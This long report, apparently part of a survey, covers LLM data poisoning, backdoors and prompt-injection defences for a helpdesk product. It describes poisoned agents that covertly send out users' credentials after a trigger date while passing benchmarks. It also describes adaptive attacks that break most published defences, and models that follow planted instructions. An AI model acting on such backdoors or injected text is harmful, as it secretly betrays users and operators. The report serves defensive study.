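In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, but 100 were not. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, but 250 documents were enough even for the larger models, which were trained on far more clean text than the smaller ones.

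A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of its data was therefore

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about twenty times their share of the largest model's data, yet the attack was no more effective on the smallest model. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

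As training sets grow, it matters more whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or on their number. If it depended on the percentage, large models would be fairly safe, since few attackers could write enough text. If it depends on the number, large models are easier targets, because a larger training set takes in text from more places and the attacker needs no more documents than for a smaller one.

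Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

People often apply the well-known figure of 250 too broadly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Researchers have since done some work on both gaps.

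### Data sets for fine-tuning

A vendor that fine-tunes a model may buy examples, pay people to write them, or collect them from tickets. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) considers an attacker who is a contractor, annotator or data supplier and can add a few examples but control nothing else. About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make a backdoor reliable, largely regardless of whether the data set held 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.

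The poisoned examples contained no harmful answers, so a filter that looks for harmful text would not have caught them. The open models still learned to answer up to about 80% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. GPT-3.5 learned to react to the trigger but stopped before the harmful part, which suggests that a model's existing safety training can limit a backdoor's effect even when it doesn't prevent the backdoor.

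In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more damaging behaviour in an agent. Their attacker is the model's publisher rather than a malicious tenant, so the threat concerns any vendor that runs a free model from a public repository. The poisoned agent worked correctly until a chosen date. After that, it still did its work but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker on at least 99.6% of requests, and it never mentioned this in its replies. Eighteen standard benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from models tuned only on clean data.

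They ran the training 161 times with different mixtures to find out how much poisoned data a working backdoor required. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced one, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, working backdoors were common. Near the threshold, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with backdoor success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although the usual measure of training progress was almost identical in all four.

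A large clean data set does little to prevent a backdoor and helps to hide it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the resulting models misbehaved even without the trigger, which somebody would soon have noticed.

### Poison in a base model

The third route is through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of web text. Developers then train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, and it was reasonable to hope that this would undo the effects of any poisoned text.

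Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that hope for agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned to teach the models to download and run a program controlled by the attacker. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by issuing commands.

They compared two kinds of trigger. The first was ordinary text that occurs naturally in requests from the targeted company, so the attacker had nothing more to do after publishing the poisoned documents. The second was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the harmful command, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

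| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures for 32 tries count a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 answers contains the command. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It is a fair measure of eventual risk, but 92.7% is not the chance that any given request goes wrong. For the rare string, a minority of prompts must account for most of the successes. If every prompt were equally risky, a 1.8% chance per try would produce at least one success on roughly 40% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

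The poison survived the later training, and the first stage of clean fine-tuning made it more effective. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models issued the command on only 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 0.4% with the rare one, even with 32 tries. After the first stage, the rates were 92.0% and 13.1%. The models had not learned to act as agents before fine-tuning, so they had little opportunity to misbehave as agents. Anyone who tested them only at that point could have missed most of the problem.

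Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and were about as good at writing commands. On similar tasks without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison, mostly with a single run each. At 250 documents, the number that had sufficed for gibberish, the attack never worked at any size tested. At 2,500 documents, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts for the largest model. The "near-constant number" of documents is thus constant, at best, for one behaviour, and it differs enormously between behaviours:

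| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Sending out credentials | Fine-tuning | About 1,000; below 750 never worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program | Pretraining, then clean training | About 500,000 for the results above; 250 never worked |

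The number of poisoned documents may not be the right measure for the last row. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model, which had read more than twice as much clean text, reached 0.8%. That looks like dilution, but repeated runs at the higher dose varied widely, so one run of each model isn't enough to tell.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds that an outsider could get text into a training set by commenting on other people's web pages. The study used stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters of one open training set. Multiplying these rates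 gives 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible. The half-million documents in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues would take attempts on nearly 400 million. Comments are only one way to publish text, but the comparison suggests that the gibberish attack is within an ordinary attacker's reach and the agent attack, at full strength, probably isn't yet.

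### From small models to commercial ones

These experiments used small models because training a large one from scratch dozens of times costs too much. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size for both triggers, with no sign of levelling off, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. But their evidence comes from only three sizes, the largest of which is tiny by commercial standards.

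Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. The poisoned text raised the largest model's preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

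The two results may be compatible. A preference between two companies is always present in the model, so later training can easily disturb it, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and clean data doesn't contain the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the type of poison matters more than the size of the model.

These experiments also left out the private filters that commercial developers use and the middle stage of training on high-quality text that many of them add. Hu and colleagues list the effect of that stage on poison as unknown. Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the planted statement 43% of the time, so the first half of the feedback attack works on a commercial model from 2025. They had no way to train GPT-5 on the votes, so the second half remains untested on it.

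For these reasons, no percentage in this research can be used as an estimate for a product. Two conclusions are stronger because a single counterexample is enough to support each: clean later training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and a good score on ability tests does not show that a model is free of one. A helpdesk vendor that rents its base model can do little about either problem. Its best protection is to limit what an agent can do if the model misbehaves.

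### Limiting one customer's influence

A vendor can do much more about feedback. Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large fraction of the training data, and suggests either capping the number of examples per user or giving a user's examples less weight as that user contributes more.

The later research on counts is a reason to set the cap as a fixed number rather than a percentage. A 1% cap would allow 100 votes in a training set of 10,000, and 10,000 votes in a set of a million. In the multiple-choice test by Hillel and colleagues, 100 votes were enough to plant false news. The cap should apply to each tenant as well as each user, because a malicious tenant can create as many users as it likes. An attacker could still sign up as several tenants, and Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses in other settings have contributed to a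 busy black market in both. A vendor could sensibly ignore votes from free trials, or act on a pattern only when several long-standing tenants agree. None of the studies described here measured how much caps reduce the poisoning of a language model, and Bursztein gives no figures for Gmail.

Held-out checks are tests that the vendor keeps out of the training data and runs on each new model. Bursztein advises keeping a "golden" set of cases that a model must get right before release. General ability tests missed the poison in the experiments of Hillel, Hu and Pallakonda and their colleagues. A check on the subject the poison targets can catch it, since the questions that Hillel and colleagues used to measure their attack would also have exposed it. For a helpdesk, such a check would ask open-ended questions about refunds, returns and account security, preferably written by the tenants.

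Such a list still won't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Pallakonda and colleagues were able to detect their own backdoor by making the model's output much more random than usual, which caused the model to produce the harmful call without the trigger. This requires a copy of the model's parameters, so a customer who rents a model through an online service can't do it. Another of their methods compares the suspect model with a clean one trained the same way, which is realistic for a large model repository but hardly for a helpdesk company.

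Delays and staged releases limit how many people a bad update can hurt. The vendor can hold votes for a few weeks before training on them, and use that time to find fake accounts and discard their votes. It can then run the new model alongside the old one without showing users the new answers, compare how the two respond to the same requests, and release the new model to a few tenants first. Bursztein recommends the comparison and the partial release but reports no measured effects for either. These steps should work best against gradual changes, such as a model granting refunds more and more often. They would not help against the agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built, because it behaved perfectly until its trigger date.

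Further training on clean data is a poor substitute for these precautions. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a second and third stage of clean training left the ordinary trigger's success rate practically unchanged, at 92.7%, and lowered the rare string's rate only from 13.1% to 10.5%.

The surest protection against the first route is not to train shared models on customers' data, because a vote that never enters the training data can't change the model. The vendor's staff can still read the votes, find out which drafts went wrong, and correct the instructions or the help articles. This is slower than training on the votes, and it gives up some improvement that honest customers would have provided. It also leaves the other two routes open.

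### What vendors' terms allow

Large vendors have made different choices. Microsoft says it does not train foundation models (large general-purpose models) on prompts, responses or the company data that Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves. Microsoft pages from 2026 show that its terms for Copilot Chat at work or school contain the same promise about prompts and responses. For home users of Copilot in its office programs, Microsoft (2025) says it may use optional feedback to improve the product. This need not involve training a model, but feedback is the route that Hillel and colleagues tested.

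As already described, Zendesk trains its own models on customer data as far as each customer allows. Until recently, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, Atlassian used a customer's data only to improve that customer's own experience. Its *Data practices built for responsible AI* announced that from 17 August 2026 Atlassian would use such data to improve its products for all customers. The change covers Jira, Confluence, the Rovo assistant and Jira Service Management.

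The terms distinguish two kinds of data. In-app data is what users write, such as pages and comments. Metadata includes statistics about that content, along with common phrases from searches and from conversations with Rovo. The customer's most expensive active plan determines what it shares:

| Highest plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | Always shared | Shared unless an administrator opts out |
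| Premium | Always shared | Not shared unless an administrator opts in |
| Enterprise | Shared unless an administrator opts out | Not shared unless an administrator opts in |

The scheme excludes government bodies, customers under American health-privacy rules and some financial companies. For everyone else, one stated use is training shared search models on common search terms. Poisoning these models, if it worked, would probably cause worse search results or odd suggestions, which is less harmful than a backdoored agent.

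The safeguards Atlassian lists are meant to protect privacy. It removes names and email addresses, combines data from many customers, and leaves out rare phrases that might identify one organisation. This last step may also limit poisoning, because a phrase that only one tenant uses would never reach the shared model. But an attacker with many accounts could get around it, and Atlassian has published no test of it as a defence against poisoning.

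The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reports that Atlassian also promises to retrain its models if a customer opts out. A vendor that can retrain a model without one customer's data can also remove a malicious tenant's data, once it identifies that tenant.

The defaults are backwards for preventing poisoning. An attacker can open a free account at no charge, and that account contributes both kinds of data unless someone changes the settings, while Enterprise customers, whom Atlassian knows and bills, contribute the least.

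## Teaching models to separate instructions from data

A vendor that can't keep hostile text out of the model's context can still try to make the model ignore it. Developers have marked untrusted text, trained models to rank instructions by source and to ignore commands in data, and put separate detectors in front of the models. Of the four steps from a planted message to a leak, all these methods target the third, in which the model follows the text as an instruction.

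### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is the easiest method to add because it doesn't change the model. The product's code marks the ticket, for example with special characters around it, and the vendor instructs the model to treat marked text only as data. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the ticket so that the model still follows the request.

Both methods assume that the model will obey the vendor's instruction about the ticket rather than an instruction inside it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the defence then depends on instruction following, the same ability the attacker exploits.

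Early results nevertheless looked excellent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates as low as 1% for these methods on the standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The benefit depends on the model, though. He and colleagues found that spotlighting lowered the average success rate of five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only from 33.3% to 29.1%.

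### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which the developer trains the model to give priority to more privileged messages. The vendor's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text from a tool or document. If a support worker asks for a summary of a ticket and the ticket contains an instruction to issue a refund, the model should only write the summary.

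Each message in the input conversation is labeled with its source. The method relies on the model giving more weight to those labels than to how the text sounds, but the results of Ye and colleagues make it doubtful that the model does so.

The first models with this training still failed often. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every attack succeeded. Current models are far better at following the ranking of instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions. Those attempts were direct attacks generated by OpenAI's own automated attacker, so the result does not cover instructions hidden in documents.

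### Training on commands the model should ignore

StruQ, also from 2024, comes closest to the two slots that Willison wished for in 2022. The software puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, divided by reserved tokens. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains a stray command and the correct answer ignores it. For example, the instruction might be to summarise a ticket that also contains a request for a poem. The correct answer would be a summary with no poem.

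SecAlign uses preference training. For each input containing a planted command, the developer supplies one answer that does the user's task and one that obeys the command. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. Its successor, Meta SecAlign, is meant for agents. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

These methods rely on future attacks resembling the ones in the training data, which StruQ and SecAlign build from a few hand-written templates. Adding more attacks is not enough to fix this. He et al. fine-tuned a small model on additional attacks from an automated attacker, and the model became better at resisting similar attacks. But the success rate of a type of attack absent from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had mostly reused two templates, so the model had learned to recognise those.

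StruQ and SecAlign also require access to the model's parameters, so a helpdesk vendor that rents its model can't apply them. It can, however, choose a model whose developer has done similar training.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that reads a document before the model does. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on both ordinary prompts and known attacks. The detector scores each document, and the product's code blocks or removes text that scores too high. A vendor can add a detector to any model, including a rented one. The method depends on hostile text being distinguishable from ordinary text, even out of context.

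Detectors can also block legitimate text, which is a serious problem on a large service. Suppose a helpdesk vendor's tenants together receive a million tickets a day, and one in a hundred thousand contains hostile instructions, roughly the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tickets would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten correct ones.

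In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PIGuard, a classifier designed for prompt injections, stopped every fixed attack on every model they tested. But PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, also removed text that the agents needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half. In tests by He and colleagues, PIGuard caused no such loss with Qwen3-4B, so the loss probably depends on the model and on what the software does with a flagged document.

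Two other detectors check how a model behaves rather than how the text is worded. DataSentinel instructs a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model fails, something in the document has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, the document is the likely cause. Both methods depend on the injection affecting the test in the same way as the real task.

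### Why fixed tests misled

AgentDojo tests every defence against the same fixed list of standard attacks, so a good score doesn't show what happens when an attacker sees an attempt fail, rewrites the message and sends it again. Many defences were also trained on similar attacks, which made the test easier still.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on the way it is presented. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand to be less conspicuous, without changing the attacker's goal, the position of the text or the targeted tool. The success rate rose against three defences, from 6.2% to 20.8% for Meta SecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% for PIGuard and from 8.3% to 54.2% for TSGuard.

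A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any product tested with that attack on that model would have looked excellent.

This had already happened in image recognition, where for about a decade researchers published defences against images subtly altered to fool a classifier, and others regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences for language models are now tested even less well, because researchers mostly reuse old attack lists or run standard attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

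### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Ten were relevant to prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The researchers used three kinds of automated optimisation and an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

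| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |
| DataSentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |

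The people in the contest collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69% of them. Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. Combining several detectors did not solve this problem.

These figures do not measure the chance that one hostile ticket will succeed. The researchers gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Against the classifiers, the automated attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a shopper writing to a helpdesk would never see. The StruQ test only required the model to output a particular phrase, which is easier than making an agent send out data. The benchmarks differed between defences,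 so 71% for PIGuard does not prove that it is better than Meta SecAlign.

The study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed test is not evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Public evidence suggests that most attacks today are unsophisticated.

### An attacker who sees less

Ma and colleagues tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who does not know which defence is in place and learns only whether an injection succeeded. The attacker uses a language model to propose a new version after each result, for six rounds, and the final text has to work across several user requests. Anyone who can post text that an agent will read and can pay for a good language model could attempt something similar.

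With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. With no defence, the same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard stopped a little under half of the attacks that would have worked. The result depended heavily on the agent's model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only to 4.6%. GPT-4o-mini is more than two years old, so the 28.0% is better evidence about PIGuard than about current products.

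The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to the document. At a helpdesk, for example, a worker might ask an agent to move a delivery to Friday, to move it to the date given in the ticket, or simply to deal with the ticket. Against PIGuard, with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded on 17.3% of requests that specified everything and 54.2% of those that left the action open. When a user has told the agent to follow the document's instructions, a planted task is hard to tell from a real one.

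A vendor can use this result without training anything. A button that only summarises or only checks a delivery is harder for an attacker to exploit than a text box where the worker can type "handle this". The drawback is that customers buy agents to avoid spelling everything out.

### Training against a changing attacker

In response, He and colleagues developed a training method called RETA. They first train an attacking model, rewarding it for successful attacks and for finding new strategies. The reward for new strategies is meant to prevent the repetition that spoiled their earlier experiment. They then train the defended model on the successful attacks.

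Before each tool call, the defended model writes a short check. It identifies anything in the latest tool result meant to redirect it, then considers whether the planned call follows from the user's request alone. If a worker asks for a delivery status and an attacker's ticket contains a demand for a refund, the refund fails the check regardless of the ticket's wording, because the attacker can change the ticket but not the worker's request.

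The training rewards the model for rejecting the planted task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly, so refusing everything doesn't pay.

Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against the trained Qwen3-4B and 3.75% against the trained Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defence. The models trained on shopping, coding and everyday tasks but were tested on banking, travel, chat and office tasks, so the defence also worked on kinds of task they had not trained on. When there was no attack, the task completion rate fell only from 61.9% to 60.8% for Qwen and from 48.5% to 45.4% for Llama.

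But each attack ran on only 40 cases per model, so 2.92% means seven successes in 240 trials, and 3.75% means nine. Meta SecAlign allowed twelve successful attacks on Llama, which is hardly a meaningful difference. On Qwen it allowed thirty, a clearer gap, but it also completed more of the user's tasks under attack, 69.2% compared with RETA's 55.8%.

He and colleagues also chose the attacks, which were six existing automated methods run without human attackers. The most successful, a search using the default settings of Nasr and colleagues, broke RETA in three of 40 cases on Qwen and two of 40 on Llama. That is a good result for RETA, but the same search succeeded in only 57.5% of cases on the undefended Qwen model, even though the researchers had picked cases where that model was known to be vulnerable. The test was therefore weaker than the one Meta SecAlign failed in 2025.

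In some of the failures that remained after training, the model wrote that the planted task was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In others, it rejected details that the user's task needed, such as a payment amount in a document. Rejecting such details would be a nuisance on a helpdesk, where nearly all useful information comes from the ticket. RETA's tests covered only single sessions, so they don't show how it would handle instructions that return later from an assistant's memory.

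Yang and colleagues used a similar idea in CoDeL, which alternates between finding attacks that still work and retraining the model on them. They report that this cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. Both results suggest that training works better when the attacks are varied and keep changing, but neither method has yet been tested against independent attackers like those Nasr and colleagues assembled.

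The results for two older defences show how much the choice of attacker matters:

| Test | Who chose the attacks | Success against Meta SecAlign | Success against PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Researchers trying to break published defences | 96% | 71% |
| Ma and colleagues | Makers of a new benchmark | Not tested | 28.0% and 4.6% |
| He and colleagues | Designers of RETA | 12.5% and 5.0% | 33.8% and 18.8% |
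| Yang and colleagues | Designers of CoDeL | 20.8% | 33.3% |

Where there are two figures, they are for two different models. The agents and tasks differed too, so differences between the attackers don't explain all of the variation. But buyers who each saw only one row of this table could form very different opinions of Meta SecAlign.

### Current models

The leading AI companies now train their models against injections, and the newest models are much harder to manipulate than those of a year ago. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In internal tests with GPT-Red, 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against the model, down from 3.77%. Since OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, some of this improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

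Gray Swan, an outside company, tested Astra on a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from its public contests earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks are strong, but nobody designed them for Astra, because the contests took place before its release. An attacker who could adapt to Astra would probably do better.

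In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares models from several companies. It adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and measures whether the attacker achieves a serious result such as data theft or ransomware.

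| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The Astra figures in both tests are for GPT-6, not the newer GPT-6.2. The error margins of neighbouring models at the top overlap, so their exact order means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is very large. A helpdesk vendor's choice of model may well matter more than any detector it could add.

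PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in showing that even the best models fail. It advertises that FrontierBreach has the leading attack success rates on models from every provider, and it chose the attacks itself. Still, its results agree fairly well with Gray Swan's on the two models both companies tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a third of the time in one test and about a quarter in the other, and Astra failed about 8% of the time in both.

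### One attempt and a hundred

Attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt. The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent show how much repetition helps them: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures for a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks and doesn't mention coding.)

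If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The measured rates are lower, by a large margin at a hundred attempts, so the attempts must be correlated. A scenario that has resisted ninety attempts is more likely than average to resist the next ten.

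A simple explanation that fits the figures surprisingly well is that 61% of the scenarios can be broken, each with a 7.7% chance per attempt, and the other 39% can't be broken.

| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts | 61% of scenarios breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 61.0% |

Three measurements can't prove this explanation, which is surely too simple. But if it is roughly right, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed against a product in the breakable group, while a product in the other group might be safe from these attacks. The 4.7% average doesn't show which group a product is in.

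Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, also suggest that the success of attacks depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card of February 2026, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model's best published figure applies to a helpdesk, and has to test its own feature with many attempts.

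### Millions of documents

A low rate per attempt still produces incidents on a large service. Take the helpdesk vendor whose tenants receive a million tickets a day, ten of them hostile. If 3.77% of the hostile tickets succeeded, the rate implied by OpenAI's older internal figure, the vendor could expect

$$10 \times 0.0377 \times 365 \approx 138$$

successful injections a year. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, it could expect about eight. Correlation between attempts doesn't change these averages, but it does make the incidents come in clusters. Since all the tenants use the same feature with much the same vendor instructions, a message that works on one retailer will probably work on many others.

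The example is only a rough guide. The number would be lower for most real attackers, who are cruder than GPT-Red, and higher if a determined attacker sent thousands of tickets. Some injections that the model follows do no harm.

Two people can look at the same evidence and disagree. The vendor's security team would see a fall from 138 incidents to eight as a huge improvement, because it means fewer stolen records and fewer customers to notify. A low success rate also forces attackers to make more attempts, which gives the vendor more chances to notice them and block the sender. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can open an account on the same helpdesk and practise on their own tickets.

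None of these methods can support a promise that records will never leak this way, which a bank considering the helpdesk might want. Narisetty and colleagues accept that such defences reduce incidents but stress that nothing limits the failures that remain. They also quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The estimate of eight incidents a year holds only while attackers use methods the model has learned to resist. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% against a better attacker, with no change to the model. If the same happened to the helpdesk's model, the ten hostile tickets a day would produce nine or ten successful attacks.

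## Limiting what the AI feature may do

The helpdesk vendor can assume that a few hostile tickets will get past its model and its detectors, and design the product so that those tickets achieve little. For example, an agent that can only look up deliveries cannot issue a refund, whatever a ticket says. The vendor's code then only has to check whether an action is permitted, not whether a text is malicious, and ordinary code can check permissions the same way every time. In 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere catalogued designs of this kind. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explains that they work by preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

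### Least privilege in the product

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. The principle has been part of computer security since 1975, and a vendor can apply much of it without new research.

The vendor first has to decide whose permissions the AI feature uses. A service account belongs to the software itself and may reach every record a tenant has. If the feature uses the support worker's permissions, planted instructions can expose only what that worker can read. That may still be a great deal, as EchoLeak showed with an employee's mailbox. To limit access further, the product's code can issue a credential that covers only one ticket and its order and expires after a few minutes. An instruction to search the archive would then fail, and a stolen credential would soon stop working.

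Read-only access is a sensible default. A summariser doesn't need to change records, so the vendor can leave out the tools that do and let each tenant's administrator add them for features that need them. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read a private note and open a web page can send the note to an outside site.

Blocking unknown outbound addresses closes some of those exits, but as Microsoft found with Bing, an approved site can relay data to an unapproved one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a restricted environment permits email, an injected instruction can still make the AI send private data in a plausible message. A helpdesk has to permit email, so its code also needs to check which data is going to whom.

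The product can ask a worker to confirm refunds, deletions and messages to new addresses. This is the easiest measure to add but probably also the easiest to overrate, because it works only if the worker reads the request.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) covered in *Prompt injection*, his series on the subject, is a quick way to decide how much freedom an agent can have. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

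- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised AI agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive data or systems, and it can change records or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent. The rule resembles the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, but its last property includes changing records, so it also covers attacks that make the agent issue unwanted refunds.

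The helpdesk agent has all three, and the vendor could split it into separate features. A summariser could read tickets and internal notes but not send anything. An automatic reply feature could use the ticket and public help articles but no private records. A third feature could process refunds from a staff-approved list without reading anything a shopper wrote.

The rule is a good first test of a design, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads tickets and issues refunds can give money away even if it has access to very little private data. Untrusted text can also carry over between sessions through solved tickets or persistent memory, so a session that seems to contain only trusted data may contain untrusted text too.

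### CaMeL

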